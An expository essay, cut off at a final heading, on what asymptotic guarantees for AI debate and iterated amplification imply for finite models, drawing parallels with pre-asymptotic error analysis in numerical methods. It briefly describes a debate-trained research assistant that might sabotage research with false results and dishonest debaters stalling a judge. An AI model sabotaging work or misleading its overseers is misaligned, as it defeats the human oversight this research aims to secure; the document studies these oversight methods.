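# Asymptotic and pre-asymptotic guarantees for AI debate and iterated amplification

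## Debate, iterated amplification and the limits in which they are proved correct

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, whose verdict serves as the training reward. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from copies of the current model, and the model then learns to imitate those answers. Researchers at OpenAI described both methods in 2018 papers. Both are part of scalable oversight, which aims to give accurate feedback to systems that outperform their supervisors. Theorists have since proved many results, particularly about debate, but under idealised conditions such as debaters with unlimited computing power or training that has run to completion.

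Suppose a company has trained a language model by debate and wants to use it as a research assistant on jobs that would take a person 5 to 15 days. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines a case much like this, where the model might sabotage research by producing false results. The company has a proof that honest answers win the debate game, but the proof covers the game's best strategies, and the company must decide whether to rely on a particular model produced by a finite training run. It therefore needs to know how far the model falls short of the ideal, and whether the proof still implies anything about a model that falls that far short.

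### Why supervision gets hard

Human feedback works when people can show a model what to do, as in labelling images. It also works when they cannot do the task but can recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip, an example from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Human feedback fails when the flaw in an answer is too subtle for the person to notice, even with an explanation.

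Training against a judge who is too weak can make a system worse. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, used Go as an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. A Go program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work only on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. A language model that trains against a fixed human judge can similarly get better at whatever the judge rewards and worse at the task. Irving expects a "phase shift" somewhere around human level, because all the evidence so far about how models behave comes from below that level.

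Debate and iterated amplification try to rely on human judgements of small pieces of a task, because waiting for real-world results is too slow and having experts read whole outputs carefully is too expensive. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of a model that designs public transit systems, where each new data point about long-term success would arrive after ten years. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that a misplaced comma in a law or contract has cost companies and governments millions. Yet nobody can pay lawyers to read a whole contract for every training example.

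### How a debate runs

In the basic version of debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the statements and picks a winner, and the game is zero-sum. A round is one exchange of statements.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a piece of software and a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input, and the first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer objects to one step, a call to an outside library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then looks up the version number and decides the winner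 without having read the rest of the code.

The judge sees only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters picked their strongest moves at each turn. If the reviewer had overlooked the library call, the judge would have seen no sign of a problem and rewarded broken code. Irving and colleagues rest the whole proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

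Theorems about debate model the judge's opinion as a judge oracle, a black box that answers one small yes-or-no question in a single step. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters and the judge can all query the oracle. A human rater answers the judging procedure's queries, but when a debater queries the oracle, the model predicts what a human would answer, based on what it learned in training. The number of human answers needed for a training game therefore equals the number of queries the judging procedure makes, however long the debaters' own reasoning runs.

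### How iterated amplification runs

Unlike debate, iterated amplification has no opponent. Christiano and colleagues start with a person H and a model X, and write Amplify^H(X) for H working with several copies of X. In each cycle, H receives a question, asks X a fixed number of useful subquestions one at a time, and then answers the original question. A second model learns to imitate H's choices so that it can stand in for H and produce training examples with less work from H. X then trains on the resulting question-answer pairs, and the cycle repeats with a slightly better X.

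For the transit design, H might ask one copy of X to compare the costs of two proposals, another to compare their usefulness and a third to look for risks, then weigh the replies. At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone. X then learns to copy H's answers to simple questions, which helps H answer slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. The method depends on H and several copies of X doing better than one copy of X. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, they still provide a useful training signal.

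If iterated amplification went on without end, it would arrive at HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on in an infinite chain. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of the amplification step, meaning that a model that already matched HCH would gain nothing from another cycle.

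Christiano calls HCH an "inaccessible ideal". Besides its size, another problem is that it may have many fixed points, as a commenter on the post noted. Some could be strange, such as a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that HCH is not unique when chains of questions never end, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad solutions. The same commenter asked about a finite version with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and passes ten questions down. That comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. Christiano guessed that people who started with no calculus could reach general relativity this way, though he added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter doubted that one day was enough even to become fluent in calculus.

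Debate and amplification have similar power in theory, but they can need very different depths for the same question. Suppose a judge can compare any two holiday destinations, and the task is to find the best of 1,024. A debate needs only two statements, because the first debater names a place and the second wins by naming a better one if it exists. Amplification has to run a knockout tournament ten levels deep.

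### What an asymptotic guarantee is

In 2025 the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, said it would aim for "asymptotic guarantees". It defined these as proofs that a process given "enough resources", such as good human data, training time and network capacity, will produce a system that meets some specification.

One way to write this is that for every tolerated error rate ε, there is a resource level R(ε) such that any run with at least that many resources produces a system that errs less often than ε. The definition doesn't require a value for R(ε), or even an estimate. If R(ε) were a thousand times the world's supply of computing power, the theorem would still be true, but the company in the opening example would have learned nothing about its model. UK AISI acknowledges part of this. It wants to pair each guarantee with separate evidence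 that training converges, and in 2025 it described itself as "currently far" from safety arguments of this kind.

Buhl and colleagues, at the same institute, use "asymptotic guarantee" somewhat differently, to mean an argument that high performance during training implies approximate alignment. This version doesn't require any resource to grow. Its premise concerns how well the model plays, which a developer could at least try to establish for a single finite model, so it suits the company better.

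Resolution, a nonprofit that members of the UK AISI team helped to found in 2026, returns to guarantees that hold as resources grow. In its version, training converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour once parameters such as training time and data are large enough. Resolution acknowledges that some reinforcement learning algorithms have such guarantees but no neural network does, and it does not plan to prove one for neural networks. It hopes instead to prove theorems that assume the training process behaves in certain ways, and then to change training in practice so that it comes closer to meeting those assumptions.

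### Which limit?

The literature on debate and amplification studies correctness in at least six different limits, and a result can take one quantity to its limit while leaving the others finite.

- The question gets longer. O-notation describes this limit: how a cost grows with the length n of the input, ignoring constant factors. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use it to prove that a judge need read only O(log n) bits for any problem that debate can efficiently decide.
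- The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The 2018 theorem of Irving and colleagues assumes this, and so does the O(log n) result.
- Training reaches an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching strategy. The accuracy result for prover-estimator debate holds at approximate equilibria, where switching could gain a player only a small amount, and the safety case of Buhl and colleagues needs training to get to such a point.
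- Data, network capacity and training time all become infinite. Hubinger needs all three for his claim that amplification by imitation ends in HCH.
- The recursion never stops. HCH itself uses this limit.
- The debate gets more rounds. Irving and colleagues use this to rank debates by power, since each added statement lets the judge settle a wider class of questions.

An example from Irving and colleagues distinguishes several of these limits. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2^n. If she is lying, her count must be wrong for the lower or the upper half of the range, and Bob points to a half where it is wrong. They repeat this on the chosen half until, after n halvings, a single number remains, which the judge tests. With n = 64, the debate needs 64 halvings. A 65th would add nothing, and stopping after 54 would leave the judge with 1,024 numbers to test.

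The judge's work grows slowly with n, but the debaters' work grows exponentially. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. That is about four billion at n = 64, which an ordinary computer can manage, and about 10^60 at n = 400, which no computer can. The theorem covers both cases because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The 2023 protocols partly remove this assumption by letting an honest debater win with computation that grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

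The main debate theorems use a number of rounds that is polynomial in the question's length, so it is finite and known for every question. With that many rounds, perfect play produces exactly the right answer. "Correct in the limit of many rounds" therefore describes these results only loosely, since the answer doesn't gradually approach the truth as the debate goes on. Extra rounds can be useless or harmful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that 2^ℓ rounds are always enough if the judge reads ℓ bits of the transcript. In prover-estimator debate, an argument of a million steps splits naturally into about 20 levels, and the honest debater's guaranteed reward shrinks with every further level.

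### Finite capability and deployment

Every real system has finite capability. Its weights and its computation budget for each answer are fixed, so it sometimes misses the best argument. Irving and colleagues conceded in 2018 that optimal play is "unachievable for any practical system", and that what matters is how debaters behave near it. In 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours that when models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays within a few turns, which he took as a sign that "we're not in the right regime yet". Experimenters have meanwhile tested more modest claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines only whether, on questions with checkable answers, debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal than hearing one adviser or seeing the answer alone.

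Deployment is the use of a trained model on real work, whether or not training continues. The proposals differ in how much of the debate game continues during deployment. In the 2018 version, the model states its answer, which doesn't have to be followed by a debate. In the 2023 version, a second model keeps looking for flaws without human raters, and users trust any answer in which it finds none. Buhl and colleagues continue training during deployment, holding new debates about the research assistant's answers and actions, and the developer regularly retrains it on the results.

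## Order, rate and pre-asymptotic behaviour in numerical analysis

Numerical analysis studies methods for computing approximate answers to mathematical problems. Many of its theorems, like the oversight guarantees above, establish that the answer becomes exact as some resource grows without limit. Real calculations have only finite resources, so numerical analysts have had to work out when such a theorem starts to apply and what they can prove before then.

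### Order and rate

An iterative method improves a guess step by step. Write e(n) for the error after n steps. The method has order p and rate C if

e(n+1) / e(n)^p → C as n → ∞.

Close to the limit, each error is about C times the p-th power of the previous error. When p = 1, the error shrinks by a steady factor only if the rate C is below 1.

A discretisation replaces a continuous problem, such as finding the air pressure at every point in a room, with values on a finite grid. If h is the grid spacing, the method has order p and rate C if

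error / h^p → C as h → 0.

The error on a fine grid is then about C × h^p, and halving h divides it by 2^p.

The rate can matter as much as the order, though order usually gets more attention. Two iterative methods of order 1 with rates 0.5 and 0.99 need 10 and 688 steps, respectively, to shrink an error a thousandfold. A smaller rate means faster convergence. With order 2 and rate C = 1, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. But if C were 20 and each error were exactly C times the square of the previous one, 0.1 would become 0.2 and then 0.8. The error shrinks only if it starts below 1/C, which is 0.05 in this case.

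### What a limit leaves open

If a sequence converges with order 2, replacing its first billion terms with random numbers does not change its limit, order or rate, because all three depend only on how the sequence eventually behaves. Predicting the error after a finite number of steps also requires a function N(ε), the number of steps after which the error stays below ε. Mathematicians call this function a modulus of convergence, and it corresponds to R(ε) in the definition of an asymptotic guarantee.

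The forward Euler method, which follows a differential equation in small straight steps, has order 1. For y′ = −50y with y = 1 at time zero, a step size of h = 0.1 multiplies y by 1 − 5 = −4 at each step. After ten steps the computed value is about a million, while the true value is almost zero. The computed values shrink towards zero only when h is below 0.04.

Orders can also mislead when someone compares two methods. Suppose that at spacing h one method has error 100h² and another has error h. The errors are equal at h = 0.01, the crossover size, and the second-order method is more accurate at every smaller spacing. At h = 0.1 the second-order method has an error of 1 and the first-order method 0.1, while at h = 0.001 the errors are 0.0001 and 0.001. Someone who needs an error of 0.05 should still pick the first-order method, which achieves it with a spacing of 0.05, while the second-order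 method needs about 0.022.

The asymptotic regime is the range of h or n in which order and rate describe the error accurately, and everything before it is the pre-asymptotic regime. In the crossover example both formulas are exact, so the only surprise is which method has the smaller error. Real methods can behave much more strangely before they reach the asymptotic regime.

### Waves on a coarse grid

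The Helmholtz equation, Δu + k²u = 0, describes waves of a single frequency, such as sound scattering off an object. The wavelength is 2π/k, where k is the wavenumber. The finite element method with linear elements divides space into cells of width h and approximates the wave by a linear function on each cell.

A common rule of thumb is ten grid points per wavelength. For k = 100 that gives h of about 0.0063, or about 160 points per unit length. Ten straight segments can approximate one wavelength tolerably well, but the finite element method doesn't find the best straight-line fit. The computed wavelength is slightly wrong, and the error accumulates across the region. In one dimension, expanding the discrete equations in powers of hk gives a phase drift of about h²k³/24 radians per unit length. Here h²k³ is about 39, so after one unit the computed wave is off by about 1.6 radians, or a quarter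 of a wavelength, which is enough to put a zero where the true wave has a peak. At k = 10, the same rule gives a drift of only 0.16 radians over the same distance.

Numerical analysts call this the pollution effect. Ihlenburg and Babuška worked it out in one dimension in the 1990s, and Lafontaine, Spence and Wunsch (2019), in *A sharp relative-error bound for the Helmholtz h-FEM at high frequency*, extended the result to plane waves scattering in two and three dimensions. For linear elements the relative error is at most

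C × (hk + h²k³).

The hk term is the error of the best possible fit, and the h²k³ term is the pollution. Making h²k³ small therefore keeps the error small. Making hk² small also makes the computed solution near-optimal, meaning that its error is within a fixed multiple of the best fit's error on that grid, whatever the value of k. Lafontaine and colleagues define the asymptotic regime as the range where near-optimality holds.

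The theorems require these quantities to be "sufficiently small" but don't give a threshold. If the threshold were 0.1, then at k = 100 the condition on h²k³ would require about 3,200 points per unit length, while the condition on hk² would require 100,000. On a unit square, that is about 10 million points versus 10 billion.

Someone who wants a small error would therefore stop well inside the pre-asymptotic regime. Wu and Zhu (2012) point out in *Pre-asymptotic error Analysis of CIP-FEM and FEM for Helmholtz Equation* that, for large k, the coarsest mesh that meets a fixed tolerance always lies in this regime. Du and Wu (2014), in *Preasymptotic error analysis of higher order FEM and CIP-FEM for Helmholtz equation*, call the hk² condition "too strict" when k is large. So a pre-asymptotic answer can be good, but justifying it requires a different theorem, which can be much harder to prove.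 The bound by Lafontaine and colleagues came more than two decades after the one-dimensional result.

Higher-degree elements reduce the number of cells needed. *Sharp preasymptotic error bounds for the Helmholtz h-FEM* (Galkowski and Spence, 2023) proves that with polynomials of degree m the error is controllable once (hk)^(2m) × k is small, provided that the obstacle doesn't trap waves. Ignoring constants, degree 2 cuts the 3,200 cells per unit length to about 560. In two or more dimensions, no fixed degree removes the pollution entirely, as *Does the Helmholtz boundary element method suffer from the pollution effect?* (2022) explains. The pollution disappears if the degree grows in proportion to log k, according to *A simple proof that the hp-FEM does not suffer from the pollution* (2022).

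A test at one wavenumber can be a poor guide to how severe the pollution effect is at a nearby one. *Helmholtz boundary integral methods and the pollution effect* (2025) examines a related method on waves entering a cavity, where the size of the effect differs greatly between wavenumbers k = 37.212 and k = 37.213.

### Newton's method from a bad start

Newton's method solves f(x) = 0 by replacing x with x − f(x)/f′(x), the point where the tangent line crosses zero, and repeating. For f(x) = arctan x, whose only root is 0, a step takes x to

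x − (1 + x²) arctan x.

Close to zero this is about −(2/3)x³, so the method has order 3 and rate 2/3. A programming exercise from the publisher Packt runs the iteration from a starting value of 0.5 in 3,000-digit arithmetic, and the number of correct digits triples at each step.

Starting from 0.5, the next three values are −0.080, 0.00034 and about −2.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Starting from 1.5, the next four are −1.69, 2.32, −5.11 and 32.3. The Math Doctors' *When Newton's Method Fails* puts the boundary between convergence and divergence at about 1.39175. The order and rate depend only on the function's shape near the root, so they can't be used to find that boundary.

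Other simple functions have similar boundaries. For tanh x it is about 1.089, according to *Full linear multistep methods as root-finders* (2017). For x/√(1 + x²) it is exactly 1, as *Newton's Method with GeoGebra* (2021) shows, because each step takes x to −x³. Starting points of 0.99 and 1.01 reach only 0.91 and 1.09 after two steps, so the first few values give little indication of which one will diverge.

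### GMRES and the last step

GMRES is a method for solving a system of N linear equations, Ax = b. At step n, it chooses x to be the linear combination of b, Ab, and so on up to A^(n−1)b with the smallest residual, b − Ax, which is the amount by which x fails to satisfy the equations. In exact arithmetic, GMRES finds the exact solution within N steps.

Greenbaum, Pták and Strakoš proved in 1996 that the progress of GMRES before its last step can follow any pattern that never gets worse. As *Any decreasing cycle–convergence curve is possible for restarted GMRES* (2009) states their theorem, for any non-increasing list of N positive numbers there is a system of N equations whose residuals have exactly those sizes until the final step.

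For an extreme case, let A move each entry of a vector of length N down one place and the last entry to the top, and let b have a 1 at the top and zeros below. The solution of Ax = b has a 1 at the bottom and zeros above. Before step N, every available combination x gives an Ax with a zero at the top, so none has a smaller residual than x = 0. The residual therefore stays at 1 until step N, which solves the system exactly.

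*Towards understanding CG and GMRES through examples* (Carson, Liesen and Strakoš, 2022) gives a different system of 21 equations with the same behaviour, in which every eigenvalue of A equals 1. In a second system, with eigenvalues from 1 to 21, the residual fell in steps to 10⁻⁸. The system that stalled had more tightly clustered eigenvalues and a lower condition number (a measure of how strongly errors in the data can affect the answer), both of which analysts often treat as signs of fast convergence.

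GMRES can also stall on systems that weren't specially built. Carson and colleagues ran it on 100 systems with randomly generated eigenvalues spread over a disk around zero, and it made almost no progress until the end. In large applications, people typically stop many orders of magnitude short of the step at which theory guarantees an exact answer, so the N-step theorem doesn't describe the answer they get. Switching to a variant doesn't necessarily make progress easier to predict. *Any nonincreasing convergence curves are simultaneously possible for GMRES and weighted GMRES* (2025) proves that the two methods can follow separately chosen curves on the same system.

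### Transient growth

If every eigenvalue of a matrix A has absolute value less than 1, repeated multiplication by A eventually shrinks any vector toward zero. The largest of these absolute values determines the rate of decay in the limit, but the vector can grow a great deal first.

Let A have rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9), so that both eigenvalues are 0.9, and start from the vector (0, 1). After n steps the vector is

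(10n × 0.9^(n−1), 0.9^n).

The vector's length jumps from 1 to about 10 after one step, peaks at about 39 after nine or ten, and falls below 1 only at step 63. If the length had shrunk by a factor of 0.9 at every step, it would have been 0.35 after ten steps, less than a hundredth of its actual value. The growth comes from the matrix entry 10, which feeds the second component into the first and has no effect on the eigenvalues. If that entry were 1,000, the peak would be about 3,900.

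This can happen only when A is non-normal, meaning that it lacks a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. If A still has a full set of eigenvectors that are not all perpendicular, the eigenvalue prediction times the condition number of the eigenvector matrix gives a bound that holds at every step. The same factor appears in a standard bound for GMRES. Carson and colleagues computed it as about 10¹¹ and 10²¹ for their two 21-equation systems, so the bound rules out almost nothing for many steps.

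### Semi-convergence

In problems with noisy data, such as sharpening a blurred photograph, an iteration that fits the data more and more closely can approach the true solution and then move away from it.

Suppose that two unknowns have true values x = 1 and y = 0. One instrument records 0.5x correctly as 0.5. Another should record 0.01y, which is zero, but noise makes it read 0.01. The values that fit these readings exactly are x = 1 and y = 1. Start both unknowns at zero and repeatedly apply the corrections

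x → x + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5x) and y → y + 0.01 × (0.01 − 0.01y).

After n steps, x is 1 − 0.75^n and y is 1 − 0.9999^n. The estimate of x is soon nearly right, while y slowly approaches a value that comes entirely from noise.

| Steps | Distance from the true values |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 |
| Limit | 1 |

The fit to the readings improves at every step, yet in the limit the answer is as far from the truth as the starting guess. In this example a pre-asymptotic answer is better than the limit, but the user has to know when to stop. A standard rule, the discrepancy principle, is to stop when the mismatch with the data is about as large as the expected noise, which requires a rough estimate of the noise. With a margin of 10%, the rule stops this iteration at step 17 with an error of 0.0077.

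### Bounds with explicit constants

The most direct way to get a finite statement is to prove a bound that holds at every step and has no unknown constants. The conjugate gradient method, a relative of GMRES for symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues, has one:

error after n steps ≤ 2 × ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))^n × initial error.

Here κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, and the error is measured in a norm that depends on the matrix. With κ = 100 and exact arithmetic, 73 steps are guaranteed to reduce the error at least a millionfold. To apply the bound, the user needs to know κ or an upper limit for it. The bound can be very pessimistic because it ignores the eigenvalues between the largest and smallest. Carson and colleagues stress that a large κ doesn't imply slow convergence.

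### Certifying a starting point

For Newton's method the question is whether a given start is close enough. The Newton–Kantorovich theorem answers it using two numbers. Ferreira and Svaiter (2012), in *Kantorovich's Theorem on Newton's Method*, write b for an upper limit on the length of the first Newton step, and L for a limit on how fast the derivative changes across a region around the start, relative to the derivative at the start. If

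2bL ≤ 1,

and the region is large enough to contain every point within distance (1 − √(1 − 2bL))/L, then a root exists within that distance, Newton's method converges to it, and the error at least halves at every step.

There is also a bound for the error after n steps. With q = bL, *A condition number analysis of an algorithm for solving a system* (2007) gives it as

(b/q) × (1 − √(1 − 2q))^(2^n) / 2^n.

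At q = 1/4, three steps bring the error below 0.00003 times b.

The theorem requires knowing L for a whole region, including points the iteration never visits. For Newton's method on arctan x, starting at 0.5, b is about 0.58 and L about 0.81, so 2bL is 0.94 and the test passes. The test fails for starting points beyond about 0.52, though the method converges from points up to 1.39. A cruder condition from The Math Doctors, that |2x arctan x| is below 1, holds up to about 0.765, but it requires knowing where the root is.

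The mathematician Stephen Smale developed a test in the 1980s that uses information at a single point. Hauenstein and Sottile (2010), in *alphaCertified*, wrote a program that applies it to systems of polynomial equations. The test uses three quantities:

- β = ‖f′(x)⁻¹f(x)‖, the length of the next Newton step.
- γ, the largest value over j ≥ 2 of ‖f′(x)⁻¹f⁽ʲ⁾(x)/j!‖^(1/(j−1)), where f⁽ʲ⁾ is the j-th derivative. If there is no largest value, γ is the least upper bound.
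- α = βγ.

If α is below (13 − 3√17)/4, about 0.1577, then Newton's method converges quadratically from x, and the root is within 2β of x. Computing γ requires every higher derivative at x. For a polynomial, only finitely many of these are nonzero, but γ is still hard to compute, so Hauenstein and Sottile replace it with an upper bound that is easier to calculate. As a result, their program can reject points from which Newton's method does converge quadratically.

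For arctan x, α is √(1 + x²) × arctan x, so the test certifies starts only up to about 0.157, a ninth of the range from which Newton's method converges. However, the test also guarantees faster convergence than Kantorovich's theorem does at its limit. *Certification and the Potential Energy Landscape* (2014) notes that such gaps are typical and that a few more Newton steps usually produce a point that passes. From 1.3, for example, four steps lead to 0.034, which the test certifies. Krawczyk's method is an alternative that uses floating-point arithmetic instead of the exact arithmetic of Smale's test and is usually more efficient, according to *Numerical Nonlinear Algebra* (2023).

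### Refining the grid

For discretisations, engineers often solve the same problem on three grids and compare the answers. If u(h) is the answer at spacing h, the observed order is

p = log₂ [ (u(4h) − u(2h)) / (u(2h) − u(h)) ],

and the estimated error on the finest grid is the size of u(2h) − u(h), divided by 2^p − 1. Neither formula needs the exact solution. Both assume that a single power of h dominates the error on all three grids, and the three answers alone can't establish that it is the right power.

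Suppose the exact answer is 1 and the error at grid spacing h is h + 100h², so the true order is 1. Spacings of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 give answers of 17.4, 5.2 and 2.1, and an observed order of 1.98. The estimated error on the finest grid is 1.06, close to the true 1.1. But someone who trusted the observed order would predict an error of about 0.0000012 at h = 0.0001, where the true error is about 80 times larger. The observed order settles near 1 only at spacings far below 0.01. If theory gives the order in advance, a mismatch with the observed order indicates that the grids are still too coarse.

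### Checking the answer itself

An a posteriori bound uses the answer that the calculation actually produced. For a linear system with computed answer z and exact answer x,

‖x − z‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ × ‖b − Az‖.

The residual on the right is easy to compute, whatever method produced z and however early it stopped. The user also needs an upper bound on ‖A⁻¹‖, which is the largest possible ratio of the error to the residual. The relative error is at most the condition number of A times the relative residual. One of Carson and colleagues' test matrices has a condition number of about 10⁷, so a relative residual of 10⁻⁸ guarantees only that the answer is within about 10%.

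When no such limit is available, a weaker check is the backward error,

‖b − Az‖ / (‖b‖ + ‖A‖ × ‖z‖).

If it is tiny, z is the exact solution of a system very close to the original one. That is often enough when the data are uncertain, and it doesn't require ‖A⁻¹‖.

Both checks depend on computing the right residual. Carson and colleagues ran GMRES on a fluid-flow problem with 834 unknowns, using a preconditioner, which transforms the equations to make them easier to solve. With an exact preconditioner, GMRES finished in three steps. When they applied the preconditioner only to a tolerance of 10⁻², the residual of the original equations levelled off at about that size, and more steps didn't reduce it. MATLAB's standard GMRES routine reports the residual of the transformed equations, so they recommend computing b − Az for the original equations at the end of every run.

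## Debate between unlimited debaters

The earliest theorem about AI debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never make a bad move. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, some choice of H makes perfect play produce the right answer in a debate of polynomially many statements. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as deciding who wins a game of Go with a turn limit.

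The proof builds up from very short debates. If nobody speaks, the judge can settle only questions that H can answer alone. If Alice may make one statement x, the judge can settle any question of the form "is there an x that H accepts?", which covers the class NP. If Bob may reply with y, the form becomes "is there an x such that, for every y, H accepts?" Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". Every PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating formula of this kind with polynomial length. In the debate, Alice chooses the "there is" values and Bob chooses the "for every" values, so Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true.

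### A debate about eight steps

A computation starts with the number 1 and repeats one step eight times. Each step multiplies the current number by 3, adds 1 and keeps the last two digits. The results are 4, 13, 40, 21, 64, 93, 80 and 41. Suppose Alice claims that the last one is 42.

She has to state the value after step four. If she gives the true value, 21, then her claim that 21 leads to 42 in four more steps is false, so Bob challenges that half. She gives 93 for step six, and he challenges the last two steps. She gives 80 for step seven, and he challenges the final step. The judge calculates that 3 × 80 + 1 = 241, which ends in 41, not 42.

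Alice could put the error somewhere else, but no midpoint makes both halves of her claim true. Suppose she gives 42 as the midpoint. Four steps from 42 happen to lead back to 42, so the second half is now true. But the first half, from 1 to 42, is false, and Bob challenges that instead.

The judge has checked only one step out of eight, but that is enough because Bob chose the branch. If Alice's answer had been right, she could have given true values throughout, and every branch would have ended in a correct step. Since it was wrong, at least one branch ended in an error, and Bob knew where to find it.

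As with counting primes, n challenges are enough for a computation of 2^n steps, although the debaters may have to run all 2^n steps themselves. Each intermediate state must be short enough to write out in the debate, which is why the limit on memory matters and the running time doesn't.

A slightly fallible Bob does much worse. Suppose the computation has 2^64 steps, Alice always leaves exactly one false half, and Bob has an independent 99% chance of picking it each round. He has to be right 64 times in a row, so he catches the lie only about 53% of the time. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to perfect play would sometimes miss arguments without deliberately misleading anyone, but called this "far from a solid argument".

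### Cross-examination

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported extending the theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class containing problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

The halving debate can't handle such problems because the intermediate states may be too long to write down. Suppose each value in the example had a trillion digits instead of two. Alice could only describe the midpoint vaguely, and she could later interpret her description in whichever way made the challenged half look right.

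Cross-examination lets Bob question a saved copy of Alice from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which half Bob went on to challenge, so it can't adapt its answers to the dispute. If Alice has settled on all trillion digits in advance, some step between them is wrong, and Bob can direct the debate to that step. If she hasn't, her copies will contradict each other, and Bob can show this to the judge.

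### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits the judge reads. For a yes-or-no function f of n input bits, the debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits, counting both input and transcript, that a judge must read to decide f correctly whenever the honest debater plays perfectly.

If a circuit with s logic gates computes f, the number is at most

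log₂ s + 3.

Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes log₂ s bits, and then Alice's three values for the gate's output and two inputs.

The same method can reduce how much the judge reads in other debates. After an ordinary PSPACE debate, Alice also writes out the judge's computation, gate by gate, and Bob points to an error in it. The computation has polynomially many gates, so the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits. Conversely, any function that a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits is in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that depends only on n.

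Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the result with an input of a million bits, for which they say the judge needs only around 20 queries. That figure is log₂ of a million, the minimum for any function that depends on every input bit. The general guarantee can be larger. If the original judge's circuit has n² gates, the bound is 43 queries, and with n³ gates it is 63. These numbers are still small, but the factor hidden in O(log n) depends on how hard the original debate was to judge. Letting the judge pick bits at random doesn't help much, because a judge who may err a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 queries.

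None of this limits the debaters' work, and Alice may have to write out an enormous transcript.

### What is exact and what is idealised

These theorems have no error term and hold at every size, so a debate over eight steps is exactly as reliable as one over 2^64. In this respect they are stronger than most convergence results in numerical analysis. The O-notation applies only to the computational resources required.

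The theorems' idealised assumptions all concern the debaters and the judge. The debaters must know every intermediate value and never choose the wrong branch, and the judge must never be wrong about the small final step. The theorems include no measure of how far a debater falls short of this ideal, so they can't be used to estimate how much accuracy would be lost with a weaker debater.

### Debates that run out of rounds

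*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) comes closest to a finite-round error analysis. Its debaters still play perfectly, but they may not have enough time to make their case.

In the model, the world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the debaters must give the value of some function f of those features, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters know every feature. They each state an answer and then take turns revealing one feature at a time, N each. They can't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it. The judge starts with correct prior probabilities and updates on each revealed feature, but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins, and the error is the distance between the winning answer and the true value of f.

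If f depends on at most N features, the error is zero, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. If f depends on N + 1 features, the error can reach 1 in the worst case and 1/2 on average.

Suppose each of ten features is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and all turn out to be 1. One question is whether all ten are 1. Another is what their XOR is, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

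| Rounds (N) | Error on "are all ten 1?" | Error on the XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

On the "all ten" question, the honest debater reveals one relevant feature per round while the opponent reveals irrelevant ones. After five rounds, the judge still gives only a 1 in 32 chance that the remaining five are all 1. A judge who initially expects zeros does worse. If each feature had only a 1% prior chance of being 1, the error after nine rounds would still be 0.99. On the XOR question, the judge learns nothing about the answer from nine features, because the tenth can always flip it.

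Dishonest debaters can also stall. Kovařík and Carey describe a question in which one feature reveals an apparent problem and another reveals that the problem has been fixed. The dishonest debater mentions the problem, and the honest debater has to use a round to mention the fix. If the fix involves k features, the honest debater needs k rounds to answer a single misleading argument.

### When the error falls early

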